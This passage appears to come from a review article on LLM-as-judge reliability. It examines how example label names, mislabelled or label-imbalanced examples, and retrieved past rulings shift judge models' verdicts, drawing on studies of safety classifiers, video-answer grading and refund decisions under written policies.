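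They then wrote two altered definitions. The first made everything about self-harm safe and everything about sexual content unsafe. The second made any mention of a listed topic unsafe, even a request for neutral information. On MultilingualPrompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average but should have changed over 15%. Their accuracy under the altered definitions fell by up to 0.15.

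The judges could apply a strange rule. When the definition made ball sports the only unsafe topic, most of them scored above 95% on a set of texts about sports and school subjects. They had more trouble when a rule contradicted a view they already held. Under the same sports rule, every request in MultilingualPrompts should have counted as safe. Most judges called them all safe, but the Claude models got 15 to 35% wrong.

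Alloula and colleagues tested the effect of label names by removing every mention of safety and asking the judges to sort the requests into category A or category B, with the same boundary as before. Under the original definition, the scores barely changed. Under the altered definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", though still fewer than they should have.

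This resembles Wei and colleagues' test with "foo" and "bar" as labels. In both, removing the usual meaning of the answer words left the model freer to follow a rule in the prompt. But Wei and colleagues conveyed the rule through examples, while the renamed prompt gave a written definition. The renamed prompt also set out more explicitly what belonged in each category for each topic, so the new names may not explain the whole effect. The number of changed verdicts also doesn't show how many of the changes were correct.

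The comparison suggests that a judge model might follow the stored verdicts from past rulings more closely if those verdicts were labeled A and B instead of APPROVE and DENY. It would presumably follow wrong verdicts more closely too.

### The same judges with mislabelled examples

Alloula and colleagues also gave the judges two to four labelled examples, first with the correct labels and then with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped. For this test they added Sorry-Bench, a public dataset in which the judge decides whether a model's response complied with an unsafe request. Average F1 scores were:

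| Examples in the prompt | MultilingualPrompts | NovelPrompts | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Correct labels | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Swapped labels | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Swapping the labels lowered performance by only 0.01 or 0.02 on the first two datasets. The larger drop on Sorry-Bench came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Tiny Aya, Command R and Command A, which were among the weakest judges on that dataset. Size doesn't explain which judges were affected, since Tiny Aya has 3 billion parameters and Command A has 111 billion.

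Judges that changed more verdicts in response to helpful material also tended to change more in response to misleading material, so readiness to change seemed to be a fairly stable trait. A designer who picks a judge because it makes good use of past rulings may therefore get one that is easily misled by bad rulings.

This experiment is a weak test of whether modern judges can safely ignore wrong labels. Average F1 can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions and cancel out. Two to four examples also give a judge very little from which to infer a new boundary across five topics. Wei and colleagues used many more examples for a single two-way distinction.

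How Alloula and colleagues chose the examples also matters. They drew them at random from both classes, so most would have had little in common with the new request. If each class supplied the same number, swapping the labels kept "safe" and "unsafe" equally common and changed only which examples carried which label. Retrieved past rulings are likely to resemble the new request and to be unevenly split between the two labels.

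## What happens when most of a judge's examples are approvals?

A store of past refund decisions may hold far more approvals than denials, and a search for similar cases can return several approvals at once. In a 2026 experiment, a small judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than human annotators did when three of its four examples were approvals. Its acceptance rate did not drop when three of the four were rejections, but the evidence for this second finding is much weaker.

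### Majority-label bias in GPT-3

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to give whichever answer is most common in the prompt, regardless of the new input. Zhao and colleagues, who first described it, gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews, varied how many were positive, and counted its "Positive" answers on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The model heavily favoured the more common label. With only one example, it often repeated that example's label, which helps explain why one example sometimes gave worse results than none.

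The bias also appeared when the model had to complete facts, such as a person's place of birth. After four worked examples, the model repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer matched one of them only 24.7% of the time.

The order of the examples matters too. GPT-3 favoured labels near the end of the prompt, and this recency bias could outweigh the effect of the majority label. In one case, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time even though three of the four examples were positive.

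A biased model may still be able to tell good inputs from bad ones. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" too high a probability on most reviews, but positive reviews still mostly scored higher than negative ones. Raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 68% would have made it 94% accurate. Calibration methods try to undo such shifts in probability.

Label bias has persisted in models since GPT-3. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz found substantial label bias in ten language models across 279 classification tasks, even after attempts to remove it. They use the term for any undue preference for certain answers, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the majority label.

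### A judge with one, two or three approvals

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the balance of labels in a judge's examples affects its verdicts. One model received still frames from a video and answered a question about it. The judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared that answer with a reference answer without seeing the video. It computed probabilities for "Yes" (accept) and "No" (reject), and the software recorded whichever was more likely.

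Each example in the judge's prompt contained a question, a reference answer, a generated answer and a verdict. Ahmad and colleagues compared four sets of four examples. One set had one Yes verdict, two sets had two, and one set had three. They used the datasets NExT-QA, whose reference answers are often phrases, and MSVD-QA, whose answers are mostly single words.

For 200 answers per dataset, the researchers checked that the generated text was identical under every prompt, so only the judge's examples could change its verdicts. Two annotators labelled the same answers without seeing those verdicts. They agreed on 85% of the NExT-QA answers and 86% of the MSVD-QA answers, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, settled the disagreements.

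| Dataset | "Yes" among the examples | Judge accepted | Humans accepted | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 25% | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 50% (set 1) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| NExT-QA | 50% (set 2) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| NExT-QA | 75% | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 25% | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| MSVD-QA | 50% (set 1) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
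| MSVD-QA | 50% (set 2) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 |
| MSVD-QA | 75% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

The annotators rejected 87 of the NExT-QA answers. The judge accepted 66 of those 87 when most of its examples were approvals, compared with 33 to 40 with the other example sets. It also wrongly rejected far fewer good answers, so its total of 73 errors was within the range for the other sets, 63 to 82. A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would see it rise by about 30 points, even though the judge was no more accurate.

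In the other rows, the judge was less accurate than its acceptance rate suggests. With 25% Yes, its acceptance rate on NExT-QA was only 1.5 points above the humans', but it disagreed with them on 63 of the 200 answers, because its false accepts and false rejects almost cancelled out. Ahmad and colleagues also report kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The two annotators scored about 0.69 with each other, while the judge scored between 0.17 and 0.36 with the human consensus. With 75% Yes, it scored 0.195 on NExT-QA and 0.209 on MSVD-QA.

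### Does the judge already lean towards acceptance?

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the examples add to the judge's existing lean. If the judge favours acceptance, a majority of Yes examples strengthens that lean and turns many borderline rejections into acceptances. A majority of No examples first has to cancel the lean, which it mostly fails to do.

There is independent evidence of such a lean in this very model. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had it grade answers to trivia questions. They assumed that a judge reaches the correct verdict with probability Pc, and that in the remaining cases it accepts with probability P₊, which they call its leniency bias. This gives

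share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − Pc) × P₊
share of right answers accepted = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P₊

A judge with no lean would have P₊ = 0.5. LLaMA-3.1-8B had 0.82, so when it wasn't judging correctly it usually accepted.

Applying the same formulas to the counts from the video experiment gives a weaker lean. For the sets with 25% or 50% Yes, P₊ is 0.54 to 0.59 on NExT-QA and 0.61 to 0.67 on MSVD-QA. It rises to 0.92 and 0.87, respectively, with 75% Yes. A mild lean therefore seems to have been present already at the lower percentages, but it doesn't obviously explain why the effect would go only one way.

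With balanced examples, the judge accepted about 55% of the NExT-QA answers, so its acceptance rate could have risen or fallen substantially. The software recorded only the likelier verdict, so the examples could change the recorded verdict only on close calls. If the examples pushed equally hard toward acceptance and rejection, such unequal effects would require about 30% of the answers to have been narrow rejections and almost none to have been narrow acceptances. That is possible, and the gap between the two verdicts' probabilities on each answer would show it, but Ahmad and colleagues did not record those probabilities. They present their account as an interpretation.

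The other work they cite helps only a little. They cite *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) for a tendency towards positive verdicts, but the bias it demonstrates is GPT-4's preference for whichever response appears first. They also cite a study of 14 models that judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the project page for that study, the judges identified over 96% of correct outputs but under 25% of incorrect ones. This shows a strong lean towards acceptance, but not how the balance of the examples would change it. The video judge was much less lenient, catching 52 to 62% of the wrong answers when its examples were balanced.

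### One skewed set and three replies

Ahmad and colleagues describe the bias as "inflation-only", which is a strong claim to base on one judge, one set of examples skewed towards approval and one skewed towards rejection. They limit the claim to the range they tested and acknowledge that a more extreme skew towards rejection might lower the acceptance rate.

The set with 75% Yes also contained a different mix of question types. It had one question about causes, two about timing and one asking for a description, while the other sets each had two about causes, one about timing and one asking for a description. Something about that set raised acceptance, since a 30-point jump is far too large to be chance among 200 answers. Ahmad and colleagues offer three arguments that the labels were responsible.

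Ahmad and colleagues point out that the generated answers stayed the same, so a different mix of questions can't have raised acceptance by improving those answers. This is correct, but the questions in the examples could still have affected the judge directly. They concede elsewhere in the paper that holding the answers fixed does not separate the effect of the labels from that of the question types.

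They also argue that question type makes too little difference. When the prompt contained one example, average acceptance ranged from 56% for questions about causes to 66% for descriptive ones, a gap of about 9 points. But that gap is between types of question being graded, so it doesn't measure or firmly limit the effect of changing the types of question in the examples.

The most relevant evidence comes from prompts with one example. On NExT-QA, acceptance averaged 60.98% for the two sets whose example was a Yes and 55.90% for two sets whose example was a No. On MSVD-QA, the averages were 78.38% and 70.97%. One of the Yes sets had the usual mix of question types, and it had a higher acceptance rate than both No sets on both datasets.

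This is some evidence that the labels affect the scores, but the individual results are noisy. On NExT-QA, the other Yes set scored slightly below one of the No sets (58.40% against 58.74%). On MSVD-QA, the two No sets differed by 12 points, more than the 7 points between the Yes and No averages. The model that generated the answers also received the examples, so these scores may partly reflect changes in the answers.

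Taken at face value, the MSVD-QA scores count against the claim that examples can only raise acceptance. The judge accepted 77.7% of the answers without examples. With one No example, it accepted 77.0% in one set and 65.0% in the other, while the Yes examples raised acceptance by at most one percentage point. Ahmad and colleagues think the scores fell because the generator copied the examples' longer phrasing, so its answers matched the one-word references less well. If they are right, the prompts with one example can't isolate the judge's behaviour and are weaker support for their reply.

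The order of the examples could also have affected the results. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order constant within each set, but the sets contained different examples with different numbers of Yes verdicts. If the only Yes in the rejection-heavy set came last, a recency bias like GPT-3's could have hidden a drop in the judge's Yes verdicts.

Majority-label bias is still the most plausible explanation for the jump, because the jump closely resembles what happened with GPT-3. The missing drop is harder to interpret. Designers have good reason to worry about a prompt full of approvals, and a prompt full of denials may not be safe either.

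### How much depends on the draw

Ahmad and colleagues also measured how much the choice of examples matters, using five randomly drawn sets. With one example in the prompt, acceptance on the full NExT-QA test ranged from 53.06% to 71.20%, depending on the example. The range on MSVD-QA was nearly 14 percentage points.

Without examples, the NExT-QA score was 55.11%. A team that tested only one example could have reported a gain of 16 points or a loss of 2, depending on which example it drew. The average gain over all five draws was 5.88 points, with a standard deviation of 6.81. A 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −3 to +14 points, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

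Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting results over at least four draws. Four draws are much better than one, but with this much variation, they would still leave a margin of error of around 11 points either way. Reducing it to about 3 points would take around 20 draws.

Sets of four examples were much steadier, except for the one with 75% Yes. The other four differed by 4.24 points on NExT-QA and 2.08 on MSVD-QA. This may not hold for other tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy could still vary a lot with 16 examples, and that changing only the order of four film reviews could move the smaller model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Larger models weren't always steadier. On one task, judging whether a text supports a claim, the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 19 points across sets of four examples.

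A judge with a ruling store gets a new set of examples for every case, and differences between these sets can make its rulings inconsistent. Balancing the store doesn't eliminate these differences. If exactly half of a large store's rulings are approvals, a random draw of four will still contain at least three approvals about 31% of the time. Retrieval by similarity could make such majorities more common.

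### A small judge and its successors

Label balance strongly affected an 8-billion-parameter judge here, but that doesn't contradict the evidence that small models are often bad at following flipped labels. A model can be swayed by label balance just by repeating the common answer more often, without learning a rule from its examples. Ahmad and colleagues changed the balance by using different examples, without flipping any labels. A set of past rulings could therefore bias a judge even if every ruling is correct.

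LLaMA-3.1-8B is also a weak judge by current standards. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent reasoning models a similar task, marking answers to 600 difficult questions true or false with a reference answer to each question. The models were 96.6% accurate with a short prompt and no examples, and 96.8% with four examples and fuller instructions. Much of the answer key came from the judges' own majority verdicts, which may inflate these figures.

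The mix of errors changed more than the accuracy did. Without examples, 81.3% of the errors were false accepts, compared with 73.3% with four examples and 52.4% with 14 examples and long instructions. Because errors were rare, this shift changed the overall acceptance rate by only about 2 percentage points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed the instructions along with the examples and did not vary the label balance, so their experiment can't show whether a prompt full of approvals would sway these judges.

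Research on a related problem gives some reason to expect that they would do better. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the order of information strongly affects models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, but hardly affects models that reason at length before answering. Label balance may affect models differently, and borderline cases will probably still be the most affected. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, changing the level of detail in the prompt reversed 2.5% of verdicts overall, but 17.5% on the 47 answers on which the judges had disagreed most.

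## How far do past rulings move a decision made under written rules?

Yao and colleagues wrote a refund request for a model to decide under a paraphrase of the refund policy of Steam, an online games shop. In the request, a customer asks for a refund on a survival game because an update removed the co-operative mode advertised on the store page. The customer bought the game nine days earlier and has played it for three hours. The policy promises a refund within 14 days of purchase if the customer has played for under two hours. Customers outside those limits can still ask, and Steam reviews their requests but doesn't guarantee a refund.

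DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in one of six tries when the prompt contained no past cases. It approved in none of six tries when the prompt included three similar past cases marked DENY, and every time when those three cases were marked APPROVE and nothing else in the prompt changed.

The team member who wrote the three past cases judged DENY to be the correct label for all of them. Each repeats the complaint about the missing mode but adds a reason to refuse. One customer wants a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes for games not made by Valve, Steam's owner. Another was banned from the game for cheating. The third bought the game 200 days earlier and has played it for 120 hours. None of these reasons applies to the new request, so the correct labels are little help in deciding whether to refuse it. In one try with the false APPROVE labels, the model's stated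 reason cited "similar past cases" and called the missing mode valid grounds for a discretionary refund.

The example above covers only six tries on one request. Yao and colleagues ran the same comparison on 99 requests, and the averages are smaller than in this example but still large.

### The requests and the past cases

One member of the team paraphrased nine public policies, each with five or six numbered criteria. Besides Steam's, they include Airbnb's refund policy, Apple's limited warranty, Allianz's travel insurance and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties. The same person wrote 310 candidate requests without a model's help, and DeepSeek decided each one four times without seeing any past cases. The 65 requests that it approved in some runs but not all four became the test requests.

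Each test request then got six near-copies, made by changing one to five of its facts. Under the policy, three of the six should be approved and three denied. Three annotators who couldn't see the author's labels checked 20 of the 390 near-copies, and their consensus matched the label every time.

In each run, the model received three near-copies as the result of a database lookup, followed by the policy and the new request. Yao and colleagues instructed it to decide "by applying the written criteria to the verified facts" and to return APPROVE or DENY with a one-sentence reason. They sampled the answers, so the same prompt could produce different verdicts.

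A second set of 34 requests came from six fictional organisations, three shops and three insurers. DeepSeek drafted most of the candidate requests and all the near-copies. The team tested each near-copy on DeepSeek twice and kept it only if it got the intended verdict both times. The fictional organisations' policies were new to every model, while some models may have already seen the public ones. The public set has the advantage that a person wrote its cases.

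A request counted as "borderline" if DeepSeek's verdict varied across four tries, which is only a rough test of instability. If the model approves a request with probability p, the request passes this selection with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. That is 88% when p is 0.5, but still 34% when p is 0.1. The Steam request, which the model approved in one of six later tries, may well be one that it rarely approves.

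The policy can still have an answer when a verdict is unstable. Three annotators judged 40 of the 65 public-policy requests and reached a consensus to approve 19 and deny 20, and they found too little information in only one. So the labels were moving decisions on which the annotators could mostly agree, at least after comparing their independent judgments.

### Working out the label effect

These are DeepSeek's approval rates on the public policies. Each rate comes from 390 decisions, six for each of the 65 requests.

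| Labels on the three past cases | Past cases that merit approval | Past cases that merit denial |
|---|---|---|
| All APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| All DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |
| Difference | 38.5 points | 44.9 points |

The label effect is the average of the two differences:

label effect = ½ × [(44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)] = 41.7 points

Each difference compares the same past cases with different labels, so only the labels or chance can explain it. Averaging over both sets matters because the facts of the past cases also affect approval. They shift it in the opposite direction from the labels, which is why the left column is lower. Two of the four rates come from false labels (DENY on cases that merit approval, and APPROVE on cases that merit denial), so the label effect measures how strongly the model follows a recorded verdict, whether or not the verdict is right.

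Yao and colleagues also showed both sets of past cases without labels. Compared with those runs, APPROVE labels raised approval by 11.0 and 14.4 points, while DENY labels lowered it by 27.5 and 30.5. They don't give intervals for these comparisons, but the DENY labels seem to have moved approval about twice as much.

Ahmad and colleagues tested a judge of video answers whose acceptance rate did not fall when three of its four examples were rejections. DeepSeek's approvals fell sharply when all its examples were denials, in cases much closer to the one it had to decide. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the DeepSeek result is a reason not to assume that examples can only make a judge more generous.

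In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) found a similar asymmetry when one conversation contained many judgments in a row. Models judged an item more negatively after a run of mostly negative evaluations and more positively after mostly positive ones, but the negative runs shifted judgments about 1.6 times as much. The shifts were largest on items the models were unsure about, as expected from the log-odds calculation.

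All these refund and claim decisions have only two possible verdicts. A judge that scores outputs from 1 to 10 might shift its score slightly towards past labels, which could matter less in a single case but would be harder to notice. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026) in which judges moved towards a previous score for the same item, even when instructed to disregard it.

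### Three models and fifteen policies

Yao and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and also tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on the fictional policies. The label effects below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Nine public policies, 65 requests | Six fictional policies, 34 requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41.7 (31.3 to 52.0) | 53.7 (40.7 to 66.7) |
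| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.7 (22.2 to 41.9) | 31.2 (18.4 to 44.6) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not run | 30.9 (16.9 to 45.7) |

The intervals are approximate because they come from resampling only six or nine policies. But the average effect was positive in every policy for every model tested on it. If labels made no difference and each policy's average were equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that all nine public policies would agree in direction would be 2/2⁹, or 0.4%. For the six fictional policies it would be 2/2⁶, or about 3%. The existence of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size, which for Luna alone ranged from 8 to 52 points across the public policies.

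DeepSeek's larger numbers don't show that labels sway it more than the other two models. Yao and colleagues picked requests that DeepSeek sometimes approved and sometimes rejected, and a label can change more verdicts when the verdict is uncertain. Luna's approval rate was between 25% and 75% on only 14 of the 65 public-policy requests. DeepSeek also ran with its thinking mode off, while Luna and Haiku ran with their default reasoning settings.

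The labels also swayed Luna on requests where its verdict had seemed settled, which is more worrying for designers. Without past cases, Luna gave the same verdict in all six tries on 45 of the 65 requests. Switching the labels changed its approval rate on those 45 by 27.2 points (17.4 to 37.0), compared with 45.0 points (28.1 to 58.0) on the other 20. Six identical verdicts don't prove that a verdict is settled, since a request that the model approves 90% of the time will get six approvals in a row about half the time. But a developer who tested each request six times would have called these verdicts stable, even though the labels on near-copies could still shift them.

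Because the cases are nearly identical, the model might have confused one of the past cases with the request it had to decide. Yao and colleagues searched the model's one-sentence reasons for details that appeared only in the past cases, and found them in 48 of DeepSeek's 2,340 public-policy decisions and 12 of Luna's. Excluding those decisions did not change any of the main conclusions. The search would miss any confusion that didn't show up in the stated reason, but widespread confusion would probably have shown up more often than this.

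Where the past cases appeared in the conversation made little difference either. On the fictional policies, DeepSeek's label effect was 43.4 points when the cases were in a user's message, 46.3 when they were in one of the model's own earlier messages, and 40.8 when they were in a lookup result. These differences could be due to chance.

### Past cases from a different request

Yao and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek was following similar cases or just repeating the most common label. They paired each of the 65 public-policy requests with another borderline request under the same policy, chosen at random. DeepSeek then decided each request with near-copies of that request as the past cases and, in separate runs, with near-copies of the paired request instead. In the second case, it might decide a complaint about a missing game mode after being shown past cases about some other problem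 with a Steam purchase.

The label effect was 42.7 points (31.5 to 53.4) with near-copies of the request itself and 9.0 points (0.0 to 16.5) with near-copies of the other request, a difference of 33.7 points (21.9 to 45.7). The 9-point effect failed the team's preset success criterion because its interval reaches zero.

A model that only repeated the most common verdict would have responded equally in both conditions, since it saw three identical labels each time. Repetition can therefore explain only a small part of the effect on near-copies, probably no more than those 9 points. The rest depends on some relation between the past cases and the request. Similarity is the obvious candidate, but Yao and colleagues caution that the two sets of past cases also differ in their facts and in the rules that decide them, so the experiment can't isolate it.

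Another test suggests that labels on merely related cases can have more influence than this. In the fictional-policy test of message positions, DeepSeek also saw clear cases that fell under the same policy as the request but were not near-copies of it. Their labels moved approval by 15.4 to 22.8 points, about a third to a half of the effect of near-copies in the same test, and this time the effect met the criterion. Existing estimates for past cases that share a policy with the new request, but not its details, therefore range from about 9 to 23 points.

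The figure that applies to a real collection of past rulings depends on what the collection contains. A shop that handles thousands of returns of the same few products will often have several near-copies of a new request on file, while a collection of varied complaints may have none. Yao and colleagues constructed all their past cases and, in each of these comparisons, gave all three the same label. A real search would often return mixed labels, such as two approvals and a denial, and would include cases that differ from the request in ways nobody planned. Yao and colleagues say that past cases retrieved from a natural stream of requests still need to be studied.

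### Requests that were not borderline

Yao and colleagues also tested whether labels matter on easier requests. They drew 72 cases that had not passed the borderline selection. For most of these, DeepSeek had given the same decision, approval or denial, in all four tries. The label effect was 4.0 points (0.3 to 7.8), which missed the team's criterion because one required test gave a p-value of 0.0504, above the limit of 0.05.

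The easier cases had no near-copies of their own, so DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request each time. Their 4-point effect is therefore not comparable with the 42 points on borderline requests. Borderline requests with the same kind of past cases showed an effect of 11.5 points (2.2 to 20.9) in this test. That is 7.5 points more than the effect on easier cases, and the interval for this difference includes zero.

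A more informative breakdown groups all 137 requests by how DeepSeek decided them during the same test in four tries without past cases.

| Verdict without past cases | Requests | Label effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Always denied | 44 | −0.3 (−3.6 to 2.7) |
| Mixed | 42 | 13.1 (3.9 to 21.9) |
| Always approved | 51 | 9.8 (−0.5 to 22.1) |

The firm denials barely moved. The interval for the firm approvals is too wide to say whether they resemble the denials or the mixed cases. If the approvals are easier to shift than the denials, that would fit the stronger influence of DENY labels on the borderline requests, but we would need more cases to establish it.

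Nobody seems to have measured how near-copies affect decisions on requests that DeepSeek decides firmly, though a busy refund desk would see this combination most often. The closest available result is Luna's 27-point effect on its 45 apparently stable requests. It suggests that the 4-point figure is low at least as much because the past cases were dissimilar as because the requests were easy.

### Thinking before the verdict

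Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which might help them work through the policy and rely less on old verdicts. Yao and colleagues compared DeepSeek with and without this thinking mode on the 34 fictional-policy requests. The label effect was 55.1 points (43.2 to 66.2) without thinking and 37.5 (25.8 to 50.0) with it, a reduction of 17.6 points (5.9 to 28.1).

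Part of this reduction probably comes from the model becoming stricter with thinking switched on, rather than from resistance to labels. Its approval rate without past cases fell from 54.4% to 25.0%, which left less room for DENY labels to lower it.

The earlier log-odds arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose every request starts at the average approval rate and labels shift the log-odds up or down by the same amount. A shift of 1.25 in each direction reproduces the 55-point effect from a starting rate of 54.4%, but produces a 45-point effect from a starting rate of 25%. On these assumptions, the lower starting rate explains about 10 of the 17.6 points, and thinking also made the labels somewhat weaker. The assumptions are crude (for example, DENY labels seem to have a stronger effect than APPROVE labels), so the split could easily be different.

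Either way, an effect of 37.5 points remained. That is close to the effect of about 31 points for Luna and Haiku on the same requests, so different reasoning settings may explain much of the gap between DeepSeek and the other two.

### When the answer is a matter of arithmetic

Past rulings can influence a decision when the written rules leave room for discretion. The Steam policy allows refunds outside the normal limits without saying when, and a recorded verdict can fill that gap. If a rule fixes the answer exactly, a sensible judge should not need the labels.

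To test this, Yao and colleagues wrote 24 requests under fictional policies, each with an answer that follows from one step of arithmetic. In a typical request, the model must count the days between two dates in different months and compare the total with a 14-day limit. DeepSeek decided each request both alone and alongside three past cases that involved the same rule and had the same correct answer. With no past cases, it was right 79.9% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 93.8% when the past cases had correct labels, but only to 81.2% when their labels were flipped.

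Flipping the labels therefore led to a 12.5-point drop, but the interval runs from −1.5 to 31.9. The result is inconclusive because that range includes both no effect and an effect nearly as large as Luna's on borderline requests.

Still, the scores show that DeepSeek did not mostly copy the labels. Since the past cases always shared the new request's correct answer, a model that only copied labels would have scored 100% with correct labels and 0% with flipped ones. DeepSeek scored about the same with flipped labels as it did without past cases. Its higher score with correct labels is harder to interpret. The past cases may have helped the model apply the rule, or it may have copied the labels when it was unsure of the count, which would have looked like better arithmetic. The test did not include a run with unlabelled past cases, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

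### Why model size is a poor guide here

The finding that small models ignore flipped labels might have suggested that this experiment would show little effect, since it used cheap models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduces Luna as "a fast and affordable model", below the mid-range Terra and the flagship Sol. OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, places it roughly at the "nano" level of earlier families. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* advertises that model as the company's cheapest and fastest small one. Neither company gives a parameter count on these pages, so "small" here refers to the models' price and intended use.

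DeepSeek's published size doesn't settle whether it would follow labels. DeepSeek (2026) describes V4.1 Flash as the smallest model in its new family, with 552 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so only some of its parameters are active for any piece of text, 8 billion when it processes input and 16 billion when it produces output. The PaLM models in the flipped-label test by Wei and colleagues ranged from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. The old rule would therefore make DeepSeek a large model that follows labels if one counts all its parameters, or a small one that ignores them if one counts only the active ones.

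Knowing the exact sizes would not make the rule apply here, because the two experiments require different things of a model. In the flipped-label test, both labels were equally common, so a model had to work out a reversed rule and apply it even though its own answer was usually firm and correct. In the refund experiment, the three labels agree and the past cases are almost identical to the request, so a model can follow them by repeating their verdict. DeepSeek also had no settled answer to this request for the labels to override.

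The scoring also differs. In the older test, a model whose accuracy dropped from 90% to 50% would not have counted as overriding its prior, even though that 40-point drop is about as large as the gap between DeepSeek's approval rates under the two sets of labels. A small model could therefore show a large label effect without overriding its prior by the older test's standard.

Yao and colleagues did not compare sizes within a family, so we can't tell from their results whether a larger judge would follow past rulings more or less. Luna and Haiku differ in far more than size, and neither was tested on requests chosen to be borderline for it. Evidence from related problems is mixed. In Temkit's experiment with runs of earlier judgments, the more capable models were swayed less. The average shift fell from 0.22 standard deviations for Anthropic's Haiku to 0.17 for its larger Opus model, and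 from 0.34 for OpenAI's Nano to 0.17 for GPT-5.2. But *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites Molfetta and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models seemed more likely to trust false legal sources that looked authoritative. It also cites Lee and colleagues (2026), whose judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. A stored verdict has something in common with an earlier judgment, a legal source and a reference answer, and it isn't obvious which it resembles most.

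## What besides the label lets a past case sway a verdict?

The facts of a past case can also sway a verdict, and in the refund experiments their effect was opposite to the label's. Both models approved requests less often when the past cases shown merited approval than when they merited denial. Other studies have looked at earlier judgments in the same conversation, an earlier score for the same answer, and the length of the examples, though not all of these studies tested judges.

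### Why swapping whole cases isn't enough

Replacing three correctly labelled denials in a judge's prompt with three correctly labelled approvals changes the facts as well as the labels. A developer who does this to test how much past rulings matter will see only the combined effect in the approval rate. Yao and colleagues separate the two effects with relabelled and unlabelled runs.

When both sets had correct labels, DeepSeek approved 44.1% of the time beside the approvals and 28.7% beside the denials. Our developer would measure a difference of 15.4 points and conclude that past rulings have a modest effect in the expected direction. But that difference combines two larger effects:

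44.1 − 28.7 = 41.7 − 26.3 = 15.4

The label effect was 41.7 points. Averaged over the two labels, DeepSeek approved 26.3 points less often when the past case's facts merited approval.

DeepSeek also approved less often when shown either correctly labelled set than when shown no past cases, where its approval rate was 55.1%. Even adding three correct approvals to the prompt lowered that rate by 11 points.

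### Strong past cases lower approval

The unlabelled past cases give the cleanest measure of how a past case's facts affect the verdict. DeepSeek approved 33.1% of the time when shown those that merit approval and 59.2% when shown those that merit denial. This facts contrast was −26.2 points before rounding (95% interval −40.0 to −12.8) and was negative in all nine public policies. Luna's was −21.0 points (−35.4 to −9.5). On the fictional policies, DeepSeek's contrast ranged from −27.9 to −32.4 points, depending on where the near-copies appeared in the conversation.

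Most of this comes from the strong cases. In a separate run, Yao and colleagues compared each set with a database lookup that returned no cases. Near-copies that merit approval lowered the approval rate by 22.3 points (interval 12.9 to 32.2). Near-copies that merit denial raised it by only 6.7 points, with an interval that includes zero.

The effect of the facts also depends much less on similarity than the effect of the labels does. Switching to near-copies of a different request cut the label effect to 9 points but only moved the facts contrast from −29.0 to −22.3 (−34.8 to −9.3).

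The averages from that run let us work out what swapping whole cases would have done in a store where every ruling is correct. Three correct approvals led to about 17 points more approval than three correct denials when the cases were near-copies of the request itself, but about 7 points less when they were near-copies of another request. Yao and colleagues don't report these two figures or give intervals for them, and the 7-point difference may well be chance. Still, a designer can't assume that a judge will become more lenient because the search returns more approvals. The small video judge did become more lenient when most of its examples were approvals, so the balance between labels and facts probably varies with the model and the task.

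### A correction or a bias?

Some of this effect might be an improvement. For the Steam request, the near-copies that merit approval differ from it only in playtime, which ranges from 40 minutes to an hour and a half. Beside those cases the customer's three hours stand out against the two-hour limit, and a judge that had been too generous might notice this and correctly refuse. (The Steam request itself can't show the effect, because DeepSeek almost always denied it anyway.)

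Yao and colleagues used their human annotators' verdicts to test whether strong past cases only correct DeepSeek's mistake of approving requests that people would deny. The cases lowered approval by 24.6 points (10.5 to 40.4) on the 19 requests that the annotators approved and by 23.3 points (4.2 to 43.3) on the 20 that they denied. So they also led DeepSeek to refuse requests that people thought it should grant. However, the groups are small, and the interval for the difference between them runs from about −25 to +24 points, so the effect could still be a good deal larger in one group than in the other.

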